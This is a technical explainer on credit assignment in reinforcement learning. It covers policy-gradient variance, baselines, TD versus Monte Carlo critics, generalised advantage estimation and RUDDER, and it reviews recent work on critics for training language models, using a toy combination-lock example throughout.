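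Most long tasks do involve irrelevant choices. Suppose an episode contains $T$ binary choices, and only one decides whether the agent passes. With a baseline of 1/2, the update moves every choice by 1/4, always in the right direction for the decisive choice and in a random direction for each of the others. The noise-to-signal ratio is again $T-1$. At 10,000 choices, the mean update is about a hundredth of its standard deviation, although the reward still provides one full bit of information.

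Jang wrote his note to correct his claim on a podcast that training with many steps has a higher variance than training with one because variance grows quadratically with length. He explains that the variance depends on the length of the response, no matter how one divides it into actions. He notes that the update is a sum of $T$ vectors, so its variance contains $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, and in the worst case the total grows as $T^2$.

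For a pass-or-fail reward, this worst case is too pessimistic. The average score vector is zero in every state, so the score vectors of different steps are uncorrelated. The average squared length of their sum is therefore the sum of their average squared lengths, which grows in proportion to $T$ if the lengths are bounded. Multiplying the summed vector by a reward between 0 and 1 can't make it longer. Quadratic growth requires a return that grows with the length of the episode, as it does when an agent adds up dense rewards. With a baseline, the total variance of the episode-level update on the lock is $T(T-1)/16$.

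Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, describe the linear growth as a random walk: each token adds a step in a partly random direction, and the final reward then multiplies the whole walk. (The first author is the same Yingru Li.) Not every token adds an equal step. To estimate its size cheaply, they use the gradient with respect to the model's output scores, whose squared length is

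$$1-2\pi(y_t)+\sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of the token the model chose and the sum runs over its whole vocabulary. If two tokens are equally likely, this comes to 1/2. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the average is about 0.02. By this measure, a toss-up adds as much noise as 25 nearly certain tokens, so the number of real choices in a response matters more than its length.

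Earlier research seems to offer a way out for agents with dense rewards. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) cites proofs from 2011 and 2013 that the variance of REINFORCE grows polynomially with the length of the episode, while that of GPOMDP does not depend on it. The second result relies on a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) gives a bound of this kind for GPOMDP without a baseline:

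$$\text{variance}\le\frac{\kappa\, r_{\max}^2\,(1-\gamma^T)}{N(1-\gamma)^3}$$

Here $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of a score vector, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $N$ is the number of episodes in the average. The bound stays finite as $T$ grows, but it becomes very large as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Without discounting, the same derivation gives a bound that grows as $T^3$. The lock's total variance also grows as $T^3$ if the agent uses undiscounted rewards-to-go and no baseline.

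Discounting reduces noise by ignoring distant consequences, so it also changes the average update. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) shows that in an early form of GPOMDP, where $\beta$ plays the role of the discount, raising $\beta$ reduces the bias but increases the variance, which grows roughly with $1/(1-\beta)$. Using only each digit's own reward amounts to a discount factor of zero. On the lock, this leaves the average update unchanged, because a digit doesn't affect later rewards.

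Discounting would do more harm than good for a language model with a terminal reward. With $\gamma=0.999$ and 10,000 tokens, the first token would get about 1/22,000 of the credit the last token gets, even if the first token started the idea that solved the problem.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) sketches an informal proof for a case like the lock, where rewards after the current step act as noise. In that case, how far ahead the agent counts rewards affects learning only through the variance this noise adds to its advantage estimates. The exact rate at which variance grows is hard to establish in general. *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator* (2019) derives upper and lower bounds on the variance of REINFORCE's gradient estimates in a standard control problem. The bounds agree on the effect of every parameter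 except the length of the episode and the stability of the system.

Errors in the rewards add up in the same way. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that if each reward has independent noise that averages zero, the average update stays the same. At a fixed discount factor, the extra variance grows at most linearly with episode length. On the undiscounted lock, noise in the dense rewards adds 10 times as much variance to the episode-level update, and 5.5 times as much to the reward-to-go update, as it would if each digit's update used only that digit's reward.

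### What do baselines and larger batches change?

A baseline makes the update less noisy but adds no information about the reward function. The agent fixes the baseline in advance or computes it from rewards it already has, so the data processing inequality applies as before. A baseline can still prevent information from being lost if it keeps the update from being zero when the reward is zero, as it did for the one-digit agent.

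The baseline that minimises noise can also lose information. On the dense lock, that baseline is 5 for the total reward, so an attempt with exactly five right digits has an advantage of zero and produces no update. This happens in about a quarter of attempts and reduces the information in the update from 2.7 bits to 2.2. A baseline of 4.9 would keep all 2.7 bits and make the update only slightly noisier.

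When an agent prefers some actions to others, the plain average return is no longer the best baseline. Suppose the one-digit agent picks the right digit 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9. With a baseline of 0.9, a right pick produces a push of 0.01 and a rare wrong pick produces one of 0.81, both toward the right digit. Weighting each reward in the average by the squared length of its score vector gives a baseline of 0.1 instead. The push is then 0.09 whether the pick is right or wrong, which removes the noise.

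The same problem affects group baselines, which treat all responses to a prompt as equally important although their score vectors can differ greatly in length. Li and colleagues argue that this lets the variance grow until the updates suddenly become very large and performance collapses, often after hundreds of steps of successful training. They therefore compute the baseline by weighting each response's reward by the squared lengths of its score vectors up to the current token. This baseline changes from token to token, so different tokens in a response get different advantages even with a terminal reward. These differences come from the model's probabilities and add no evidence about which tokens were right.

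In their tests on reasoning, with and without tools, groups of four responses per prompt performed as well as groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens in total. If the responses were similar in length, the smaller groups needed only about a third as many pass-or-fail rewards. This suggests that most of the extra rewards in the larger groups served to average out noise.

*Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) also addresses the large updates that follow rare mistakes. Its method accounts for how improbable an action was, which reduces the variance from rare actions with negative advantages. It outperformed REINFORCE and PPO on image classification, sequence modelling and continuous control. It also shifts the average update towards hard decisions, so lower variance may not explain the whole improvement.

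Group averages can also replace a critic outside language models. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) uses them instead of PPO's critic on standard control tasks, where many simulations run in parallel. Under mild assumptions, its gradient estimate converges to the correct value as the groups get larger.

A larger batch contains more rewards, so it can contain more information in total, but no more per episode. Averaging $N$ independent updates divides the variance by $N$. On the dense lock, averaging nine episode-level updates reduces the standard deviation to the size of the mean, and the average still points the wrong way for about 13% of digits. With the terminal reward, reaching the same ratio takes about a thousand episodes, which contain one success on average.

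## What can a critic recover?

When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, a critic can help a policy gradient method estimate which steps were good. All the information the critic adds comes from earlier episodes, and the current episode supplies only that one reward.

### How TD errors add up

When we add up the TD errors of an episode, nearly all of the critic's estimates cancel. Each one enters twice, with a plus sign as the estimate after one step and with a minus sign as the estimate before the next. The estimate after the last step is zero, because no more rewards can follow. Without discounting, this leaves

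$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big)=R-V(s_1)$$

The TD errors in an episode add up to the return minus the critic's first estimate, whatever the estimates in between. Suppose a model writes a three-line proof. The critic estimates the proof's chance of success at 0.4 before the first line, 0.7 before the second and 0.6 before the third, and then the proof fails. The TD errors are +0.3, −0.1 and −0.6, which add up to −0.4. If the proof had passed, the last TD error would have been +0.4 and the other two would have been the same.

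The one-bit limit for a pass-or-fail reward still holds with a critic. Before the reward arrives, the agent can already compute every TD error except the last, because the critic's parameters are part of the training history. An episode with 10,000 TD errors therefore provides no more new information about the reward function than an episode with a single advantage.

Errors in the critic's estimates cancel when the TD errors are added up, but not in the update, because the policy gradient multiplies each TD error by a different score vector. If the critic estimates the value after the first line as 0.7 when it should be 0.4, the first line gets 0.3 too much credit and the second gets 0.3 too little.

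A critic retains information from earlier episodes. By the data processing inequality, a critic trained only on those episodes can't hold more information about the reward function than they supplied. After a hundred different codes have failed on the terminal lock, the critic can hold at most $\log_2(1024/924)$, or about 0.15, of the code's 10 bits.

### The lock before and after the first success

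Most critics would hold even less than that. If all the estimates start at zero, every failure matches them, so the TD errors are zero and the policy doesn't change. A neural network usually starts with small random estimates, so its TD errors are not zero, but they are unrelated to the code.

After the lock has opened once, a critic that has stored the code can score each digit. While the policy still picks at random, the chance of success starts at 1/1,024, doubles with every right digit and drops to zero at the first mistake. The TD error is +1/1,024 for a right first digit and −1/1,024 for a wrong one. If the first nine digits are right, the TD error for the tenth is +1/2 or −1/2. Digits after a mistake have a TD error of zero because the attempt has already failed.

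The agent can now learn from failed attempts. If the first mistake is at the fourth digit, the update reinforces the three digits before it and discourages the fourth. This reduces the noise-to-signal ratio for all ten digits from 1,022 to 101. Using the same critic just as a baseline, by subtracting its estimate from the final reward, only reduces the ratio to 921.

The average update is still 1/2,048 for each digit, because a correct critic removes noise from the gradient estimate without changing its average. A critic that estimates the return of the *best* policy would instead put the chance of success at 1 until the first mistake and 0 afterwards, so the only nonzero TD error would be −1 at the mistake. The average update on the first digit would then be 1/4, or 512 times as large. This is no longer the gradient of the current policy's return, but Jia and colleagues' result on advantages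 as step rewards implies that it doesn't change which policy is best.

In the dense lock, a critic can help from the first attempt because it needs no information about the code, which the rewards supply. A random digit earns 1/2 on average, so the critic only has to predict a return of 1/2 times the number of digits left. The TD error for each digit is then that digit's reward minus 1/2, which is the update that had no noise.

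### Pooling results from different episodes

A critic can learn in two ways. *Monte Carlo* learning averages the returns that followed each state. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, instead moves the estimate for a state towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next state:

$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\,\delta_t$$

TD learning can estimate a state's value using results from episodes that never visited that state. Suppose states A and B both lead to state C, with no reward on the way. The agent has visited A 10 times and B 1,000 times. Monte Carlo learning estimates the value of A from 10 results. TD learning sets the value of A equal to the value of C, which it estimates from all 1,010 results. If each result has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimate falls from $\sigma^2/10$ to $\sigma^2/1010$, about a hundredfold. With a pass rate of one half, the typical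 error falls from 0.16 to 0.016.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, work out how large this gain is in general. They assume a fixed policy, a finite number of states and a separate estimate for each one. As the number of episodes grows, the ratio of the mean squared errors of the two methods approaches

$$\frac{\text{error}_{\text{TD}}(s)}{\text{error}_{\text{MC}}(s)}\;\to\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\mu_s}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}[N(s\to s')]}{\mathbb{E}[N(s')]}\right]$$

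Here $N(s')$ is the number of visits to state $s'$ in an episode, and $N(s\to s')$ is the number of those visits that come after a visit to $s$. The fraction is the share of the data on $s'$ that comes from episodes that had already visited $s$. The average over $\mu_s$ gives the most weight to states that often follow $s$ and have the most uncertain next step. For state A, all the weight is on C, so the ratio is 10/1,010.

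The gain from pooling is smaller if some of the uncertainty comes before the paths meet, because data from B help the agent estimate the value of C but not how often A leads there. Suppose A and B each lead to C only half the time and otherwise to certain failure, while C leads to success half the time. The formula then gives 0.34, so pooling reduces the variance only about threefold.

Pooling helps even more when the agent has to compare states, as it does when computing an advantage. In the original example, TD learning gives A and B the same value because both use the estimate for C, so their difference is correctly zero even if that estimate is badly wrong. Monte Carlo learning would give A and B different values because of chance differences between their results.

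Cheikhi and Russo tested both effects on a simulated process with 120 steps and five possible states at each step. After 2,000 episodes, the mean squared error for a state's value was about five times smaller with TD learning than with Monte Carlo. For the difference in value between two states, it was up to 100 times smaller. The Monte Carlo error for the difference grew in proportion to episode length, while the TD error stayed constant. Cheikhi and Russo prove that the TD error depends on the *crossing time*, roughly the number of steps before paths from the two states reach a common state.

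If the paths never meet before the end, the two methods give identical estimates. This is true of the lock, because the state is the list of digits so far and only one sequence of choices leads to each list. It is also true of a language model if the critic keeps a separate estimate for every possible text. A neural network can also pool by giving similar estimates to similar texts, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

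### When pooling gives the wrong answer

TD learning can pool data because it ignores how the agent reached a state, but this can also bias its estimates. Cheikhi and Russo give the example of a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout page. TD learning estimates the sales from each version by multiplying its click rate by the purchase rate among all visitors to the checkout page. If a misleading version attracts clicks from people who then don't buy, TD learning will overestimate its sales because it uses the shared purchase rate.

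The same problem can arise in the example with A, B and C. Suppose visitors who reach C from A succeed 90% of the time, while those from B succeed only 50% of the time. The pooled estimate is

$$\frac{10\times0.9+1000\times0.5}{1010}\approx0.50$$

The pooled estimate is wrong by 0.40 for A, while an average of A's own 10 results would typically be wrong by about 0.09. More episodes would reduce the Monte Carlo error, but the pooled estimate would still be wrong as long as B remained the more common starting point.

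The shop could avoid the bias by recording which version each visitor saw and treating every combination of version and checkout as a separate state, but that would also remove all the pooling. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how an agent should learn a description of its state that omits enough detail to pool data without losing anything important.

### How slowly a terminal reward spreads

A one-step TD update moves information back by only one step. The first time the lock opens, only the estimate for the first nine right digits changes. The agent then has to get those nine digits right again before the estimate for the first eight can change, which takes another 512 random attempts on average. The next step back takes 256 attempts, and so on. For the first trace of the reward to reach the start of the episode, the agent needs

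$$512+256+\dots+2=1022$$

further attempts on average. With a step size of 0.1, each estimate moves only a tenth of the way towards the next one, so this first trace would be roughly a ten-billionth of the reward. Monte Carlo learning changes the estimates for all ten states after the first success.

According to *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), the number of TD updates needed to correct the bias from a delayed reward grows exponentially with the delay for agents whose paths vary because of chance or exploration. On the lock, learning is exponentially slow because a random agent so rarely repeats a successful sequence. An agent that always followed the same path would move the reward back one step per episode.

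Monte Carlo learning has the opposite weakness. Arjona-Medina and colleagues illustrate it with someone who repairs and sells watches and wants to know whether a particular brand is worth repairing. The profit from each watch also depends on delivery costs, which vary for reasons unrelated to the brand, such as the weather. An average of the final profits is correct in the long run, but the repairer has to sell many watches before the variation in delivery costs evens out.

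### Choosing between bias and noise

*Generalised advantage estimation* lets a designer choose how much to trust the critic. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add the later TD errors to each step's own, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ per step. Without discounting, the estimate is

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

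At $\lambda=0$, the advantage is the step's own TD error. At $\lambda=1$, the later estimates cancel, leaving the reward-to-go minus $V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so errors in its estimates do not bias the update. The advantages for the failed proof above are as follows.

| λ | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
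| 0.95 | −0.34 | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.70 | −0.60 |

With a low $\lambda$, the update reinforces the first line even though the proof failed. This is appropriate if the critic evaluated that line correctly. With a high $\lambda$, the failure counts against all three lines, including any good ones.

On the dense lock with a correct critic, the noise-to-signal ratio rises from 0 at $\lambda=0$ to 0.3 at $\lambda=0.5$, 3.2 at $\lambda=0.95$ and 4.5 at $\lambda=1$. In long episodes, early steps can still depend on the critic even when $\lambda$ is high, because at $\lambda=0.95$ only 0.6% of the final TD error reaches a step 100 steps before the end.

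Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise. An agent can reduce noise by collecting more episodes, but a biased update may lead it to a poor policy no matter how many it collects. In their experiments with simulated robots, values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and $\lambda=0$ performed poorly. For a two-legged robot learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common starting value.

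The best choice may also change during training. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that less noisy estimates gave faster progress at first, while low bias was important for the best final performance.

The order of the updates also matters. Schulman and colleagues update the policy before fitting the critic to the new episodes. If they fitted the critic first and it matched the results perfectly, every TD error could become zero, and the policy would get no update even though the episodes contained new information.

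### TD and Monte Carlo learning in experiments

In *TD or not TD* (2018), Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared the two approaches in a three-dimensional maze. Each agent saw only the view in front of it and earned a reward of 1 for each health kit it collected. Most of the agents estimated the future reward for each action and chose the action with the highest estimate, but the researchers also tested an actor-critic method.

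The TD agents added up the actual rewards over the next 5 or 20 steps and estimated the rest. The Monte Carlo agent learned only from actual rewards and ignored any more than 32 steps ahead, which reduced the noise that makes full returns hard to learn from. The researchers trained all the agents with the same software and similar networks, then changed one feature of the task at a time.

The TD agents did clearly better when the only reward came at the end. When the episode ended with the first health kit, the 20-step TD agent scored 75.9 and the Monte Carlo agent scored 43.3. When it ended with the second kit, the scores were 75.5 and 64.0. Amiranashvili and colleagues attribute the gap to the Monte Carlo agent's limited horizon, so these results don't show how an agent that learned from full returns would have done.

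When every reward was delayed by two steps, performance fell by 8–12% for the Monte Carlo and 20-step agents, and by 30–40% for the 5-step agents. With a delay of eight steps, the 5-step agents could hardly survive to the end of an episode. The Monte Carlo agent did best at every delay where any agent still learned something useful. With a delay of 32 steps, all the agents failed.

The researchers made rewards sparse by reducing the number of kits in the maze from 16 to 4 or 2. The Monte Carlo agent matched the 20-step TD agent and beat the 5-step agents. This was surprising because, with two kits, even a human player needed 44 steps on average to get from one to the next, which is beyond the Monte Carlo agent's horizon.

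Amiranashvili and colleagues think Monte Carlo learning did well because it trains the network's vision on actual results instead of its own guesses. They tested this by training the visual part of the network with one method, freezing it, and retraining the rest in a combat game. A TD agent scored 18.0 with vision trained by TD learning and 31.8 with vision trained by Monte Carlo learning. TD agents did well in simple grid worlds, where they didn't have to interpret images.

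TD agents that used 20 actual rewards before relying on an estimate did better than those that used far fewer or far more. Each result averages only three trained models, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Replaying old episodes

In *experience replay*, an agent stores old episodes and trains on them again. This can move more of the information in those episodes into the policy or the critic, but it adds no new information about the reward function, since the episodes are already part of the history.

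On the terminal lock, one update with a step size of 1 after the first success raises the chance of opening the lock to only 1 in 115. If the agent applies the update ten times, recalculating the score vectors each time, the chance rises to 37%. Replay also speeds up a critic. Its value estimate for the starting state begins to reflect the reward after nine replays of the successful attempt, compared with 1,022 new random attempts.

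However, a policy gradient is an average over episodes from the current policy, and replayed episodes came from older policies. Ordinary replay therefore changes the average update unless the agent corrects for the difference. Choosing which episodes to replay can add further bias. If the agent replays only its success on the lock, the critic will learn to predict success after every right digit. This is harmless on the lock, because those predictions are correct for the best policy. On a task where luck matters, the critic would overestimate how reliably the same actions lead to success.

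Many actor-critic methods depend on replay. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) tested three popular methods with smaller and smaller replay buffers, and all three learned less well. The paper's own method, AVG, learned successfully from each step as it came, without storing past experience, so a policy gradient method with a critic can learn without replay.

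### Redistributing the return

RUDDER, the method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose, turns a terminal reward into dense rewards. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The network learns to predict the final return at every step of a completed episode. The reward for each step is then the change in the prediction:

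$$\tilde r_t=\hat R_t-\hat R_{t-1}$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, and the prediction before the first step is set to zero. A final correction adds the difference between the actual return and the last prediction. The new rewards therefore add up to the original return, so the best policy stays the same. Like TD errors, the new rewards spread a result over an episode without adding information about it.

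The ideal new reward for an action is the true expected return after that action minus the true expected return after the previous one. With these rewards, the expected future reward is zero after every action, so the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward alone. On the terminal lock, the ideal rewards from the second digit onwards equal the TD errors of a correct critic.

RUDDER differs from an ordinary critic mainly in how it learns. Its network trains on the final returns of completed episodes, so the reward doesn't have to spread back one step at a time. The researchers also expect it to make fewer false changes in its predictions. An ordinary network estimates each state afresh, so any change in its error looks like a reward. RUDDER's LSTM can carry its previous prediction forward until something relevant happens.

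The network could still predict the return without identifying which step caused it. On the lock, the final state lists all ten digits, so the network could predict the return from that state alone. RUDDER avoids this by giving the network the differences between successive states, so that it has to detect each digit as the agent enters it.

RUDDER also stores unusual episodes in a "lessons" buffer and more often replays the ones it predicts badly. But it can't redistribute the reward from a success that hasn't happened yet. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) uses a version of RUDDER that starts training its network only after the buffer has more than 256 episodes and at least two different returns. On the terminal lock, meeting both conditions would take about 1,024 attempts on average.

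In three small tasks designed to have delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than TD learning, and its advantage grew with the delay. In one of them, the agent got a reward at the end for defusing a bomb, but small immediate rewards for running away from it.

The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. Adding RUDDER to PPO gave higher final scores on 29 games and lower scores on 23. If RUDDER made no difference, a split at least this favourable would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. PPO learned faster with RUDDER on 32 games, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a benefit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also report considerable improvements on four games they selected for their delayed rewards, such as *Bowling*, where the score comes only at the end of the episode. They warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are immediate, because training the extra network takes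 time. RUDDER also has trouble with very long sequences and can introduce misleading rewards.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) groups RUDDER with Temporal Value Transport, in which an agent looks up past moments in a separate memory and credits them for the current return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that Temporal Value Transport doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Arumugam and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training a network like RUDDER's to predict each reward from the steps before it and giving more weight to steps where its prediction is most uncertain.

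### New bits from one attempt at the lock

The table below gives the new information about the code that an update can carry from one attempt, excluding information already stored in the critic. Once the lock has opened, the critic's TD errors show where each later attempt first went wrong. For a random attempt, this would give a learner that had not seen the success 2 bits on average, but the agent already had those bits.

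| | One advantage for the whole attempt | A separate advantage for each digit |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | At most 1 bit; 0.011 on the first attempt | At most 1 bit; 0.011 on the first attempt |
| Dense reward | At most 3.5 bits; 2.7 on the first attempt | At most 10 bits; 10 on the first attempt |

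## Do critics help when training language models?

Critics can help train language models, mainly when each update averages few responses or when the responses are long and take a lot of compute to generate. Ordinary critics have often failed because they start with poor estimates and training relies on those estimates too heavily. Researchers have since fixed several of these problems, but neither a critic nor a group baseline works better in every case.

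### Why text is a hard case

Robots and game-playing agents often return to familiar positions, but a language model almost never returns to the same half-written text. Its critic therefore has to estimate the value of a new text from similar texts seen earlier.

Judging a partial solution can be nearly as hard as the task itself. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the example of a half-filled Sudoku grid. To judge it, a critic has to determine whether the grid can still lead to a solution, which means solving much of the puzzle.

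The critic also has a strong competitor. A language model can answer the same prompt many times, and the average reward already shows how hard the prompt is. If the pass rate is $p$ and training compares each of $K$ responses with the mean of the others, the variance of the advantage is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{K}{K-1}$$

A baseline equal to the true pass rate would give $p(1-p)$. Groups of eight come within 14% of that, and groups of 16 within 7%. A critic that only predicted how hard each prompt was would therefore add little to groups of this size. To be useful, a critic has to estimate how the chance of success changes during a response, or make groups unnecessary so that every response can answer a different prompt.

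### Sampling new endings

Unlike most environments, text lets training return to any point in a response and have the model finish it again, because adding a token always produces the same new text. *VinePPO* (2024), by Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues, found that the estimates of PPO's critic were poor and replaced them with the average reward of several new endings generated from the same point. This estimate is unbiased, and the new endings add information that a critic doesn't, because each one gets its own reward.

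Writing new endings from each step also takes a lot of computation. Suppose a response has 20 steps and the model writes eight new endings from each. An ending is half as long as a full response on average, so this takes as many tokens as 80 more responses. Even then, if a step raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, the measured change of 0.3 has a standard deviation of about 0.24. These errors average out over many responses, but so would the noise if the same tokens were used for 80 ordinary responses. An agent that edits files or uses websites is even harder to restart from a given step, because its environment must also be restored to its earlier state.

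### How developers came to drop the critic

For years, developers trained language models on human preferences using PPO and a critic. The critic was usually a copy of the language model that output a single number instead of a next token. GRPO, which the *DeepSeekMath* paper introduced in 2024, removed the critic. After DeepSeek-R1 reached strong results with GRPO, open-source developers largely abandoned critics. Developers cited memory use, simplicity and unreliable value estimates as reasons, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026).

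ByteDance's 2025 papers on VC-PPO and VAPO traced the critic's unreliable estimates to how the critic is initialized and to how the final reward signal decays over a long response.

When a language model is trained on human preferences, the critic can start as a copy of the model that scores responses, so its first estimates are already close to real rewards. Lambert describes this as the convention since InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. If a program checks the answers instead, there may be no scoring model to copy. The critic then starts with a random output layer, and its early TD errors are mostly noise. VC-PPO therefore trains the critic on responses from the unchanged policy before reinforcement learning begins.

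The fading comes from $\lambda$, the setting in generalised advantage estimation that controls how much training trusts the critic. At the common value of 0.95, the first token of a 10,000-token response gets practically none of the final TD error. VC-PPO trains the critic itself with $\lambda=1$, which means on the actual final rewards. VAPO also adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $L$ of the response:

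$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The first token's share is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length. It is 51% for $\alpha=1.5$ but only 0.0045% for $\alpha=0.1$.

Wei and colleagues list VAPO among several critic-based methods with strong reported results compared with GRPO. They add that such comparisons usually cover only one batch size and a narrow range of tasks.

Venkatraman and colleagues note that several earlier studies compared $\lambda=1$ only with values low enough to drown out the final reward. The DeepSeek-R1 paper, for instance, compared 1 with 0.95. When Venkatraman and colleagues ran their own test with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, 1 was clearly beaten by a value of about 0.99989, which a developer trying only round numbers would have missed.

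### Faults in the standard recipe

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, used a deliberately easy test to look for other faults. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly full marks. With standard PPO, the reward rose and then collapsed.

PPO limits how much an update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. Limiting the absolute change instead made training stable at $\lambda=1$. Training became unstable again at $\lambda=0.99$, where the critic's errors enter the update. One cause was that the critic's output was unbounded, so it predicted chances of success outside the range from 0 to 1. Once Qi and colleagues confined the output to that range, the reward approached its maximum.

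They also found that a bad critic can look accurate. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's training targets include its own earlier predictions. The critic soon explained almost all the variation in those targets, while the policy's training was still unstable. Training the critic on final rewards, as VC-PPO does, made explained variance a meaningful measure and the policy more stable.

Another fault was that the software rescaled the advantages computed with the critic to the same spread in every batch. When a policy is nearly perfect, the advantages should shrink towards zero so that the updates shrink too. Rescaling instead turns the small errors that remain into full-sized updates.

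Qi and colleagues then compared a critic that had these corrections to groups of 16 responses per prompt, using the same total number of responses. The critic did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,300 problems. With two 30-billion-parameter models, it did better on one and about as well on the other. With the first of these, a critic that had the ByteDance improvements but still used rescaling and an unbounded output stopped improving on new competition problems after 100 steps. These comparisons leave out the extra computation and memory the critic needs.

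### Does a larger critic judge better?

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, adopted VC-PPO's remedies and found them insufficient. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed model would succeed from partial maths solutions, then checked the predictions against the results of several new completions. Critics of every size made similar errors, and their accuracy varied sharply with the random seed.

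Shan and colleagues think this happens because an ordinary critic produces its estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers, while some value functions probably need more sequential steps of computation than any such pass allows. Their theory concerns worst cases and does not show that maths solutions are among them, although the results fit it.

Their alternative is a critic that reasons in writing before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its estimates improved more with size and depended less on the seed. Policies trained with it eventually did better on six maths benchmarks than policies trained with an ordinary critic.

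A critic that is good at maths also needs information about the model it is judging. GPT-5 estimated values poorly when it had too little of this information. A strong mathematician can spot an error in a proof without knowing how likely the author is to notice and correct it. Shan and colleagues therefore give their critic the policy's size and recent average reward. The critic also has to write out its reasoning for each segment it scores, so its better estimates use many more tokens than an ordinary critic's single pass.

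### Value information already in the model

In February 2026, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou reported in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* that language models already contain estimates of this kind, concentrated in a small number of neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer passes on to the next. They trained a small network to predict the final reward from one layer's neurons, then removed the neurons it weighted least. Fewer than 1% of the neurons predicted success about as well as all of them did, even before the language model began its answer.

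They then set the most important 1% of these *value neurons* to zero, in one early layer at a time. Averaged over four layers, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a maths test fell from 75% to 20%. Removing the same number of random neurons hardly changed it. They also tested factual recall in one layer, where scores changed by less than four points in either direction.

Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The chosen neurons may overlap with neurons that simply have large activations, and removing those could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to reward.

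The critic on the lock started from nothing, but the finding suggests that a language model's critic need not. A critic copied from the policy also starts with whatever the policy learned in pre-training, without needing earlier rewards to learn it. The finding suggests a design that takes less compute too, in which the critic is a small addition to the policy's own network. Some systems already do this.

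However, predicting success before the answer begins mostly requires telling easy prompts from hard ones, which a group baseline already does. Credit assignment requires estimating how the chance of success changes along the way. Xu and colleagues also found a small set of neurons that predict the TD error of each paragraph, which is closer to what a critic needs. They trained that predictor only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, so it may be less reliable for ordinary steps. The critics in Shan and colleagues' experiment also had pre-trained networks, but they did not improve with size.

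### Showing the critic the answer

A critic is only needed during training, so it can use information that the policy can't. A *privileged critic* might get the reference answer to a maths problem or the hidden tests for a program. The extra input must not depend on the token that the critic is evaluating, which allows a reference answer but rules out the eventual result of the same response.

Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI compared a group mean, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic on the same 4-billion-parameter model. They set $\lambda=1$, so the critics served only as baselines. The ordinary critic did better than the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, slightly worse at predicting what programs do, and much worse on Sudoku. The privileged critic did best on all three.

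The critic helped most on Sudoku, where it had access to the solved grid. On the programming task, it had access to the other three responses to the same prompt and their rewards, but no reference answer. These results are rewards during training, from two or three runs per method, and the critics were trained for only 20 steps before reinforcement learning began.

A privileged critic gets around the one-bit limit because the reference answer gives it a second source of information about the reward function. On the lock with a terminal reward, a critic that knew the code could show where the first attempt went wrong, without waiting for a success. But like any correct critic, it would leave the average update unchanged. That update is tiny at low pass rates, so learning would still start slowly.

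The benefit also depends on the data. Qi and colleagues found that showing the critic the reference answer sped up learning on their large set of problems. On the small set, accuracy on new problems rose faster but peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting. When another model graded open-ended responses against a list of criteria, giving the critic that list improved its predictions but not the policy.

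Venkatraman and colleagues also tried mixing the group mean with an ordinary critic's estimate. Their method, TETHER, starts with the group mean alone and shifts weight to the critic as its predictions improve. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks they tried. It beat the group mean on two, matched it on one and still did worse on Sudoku.

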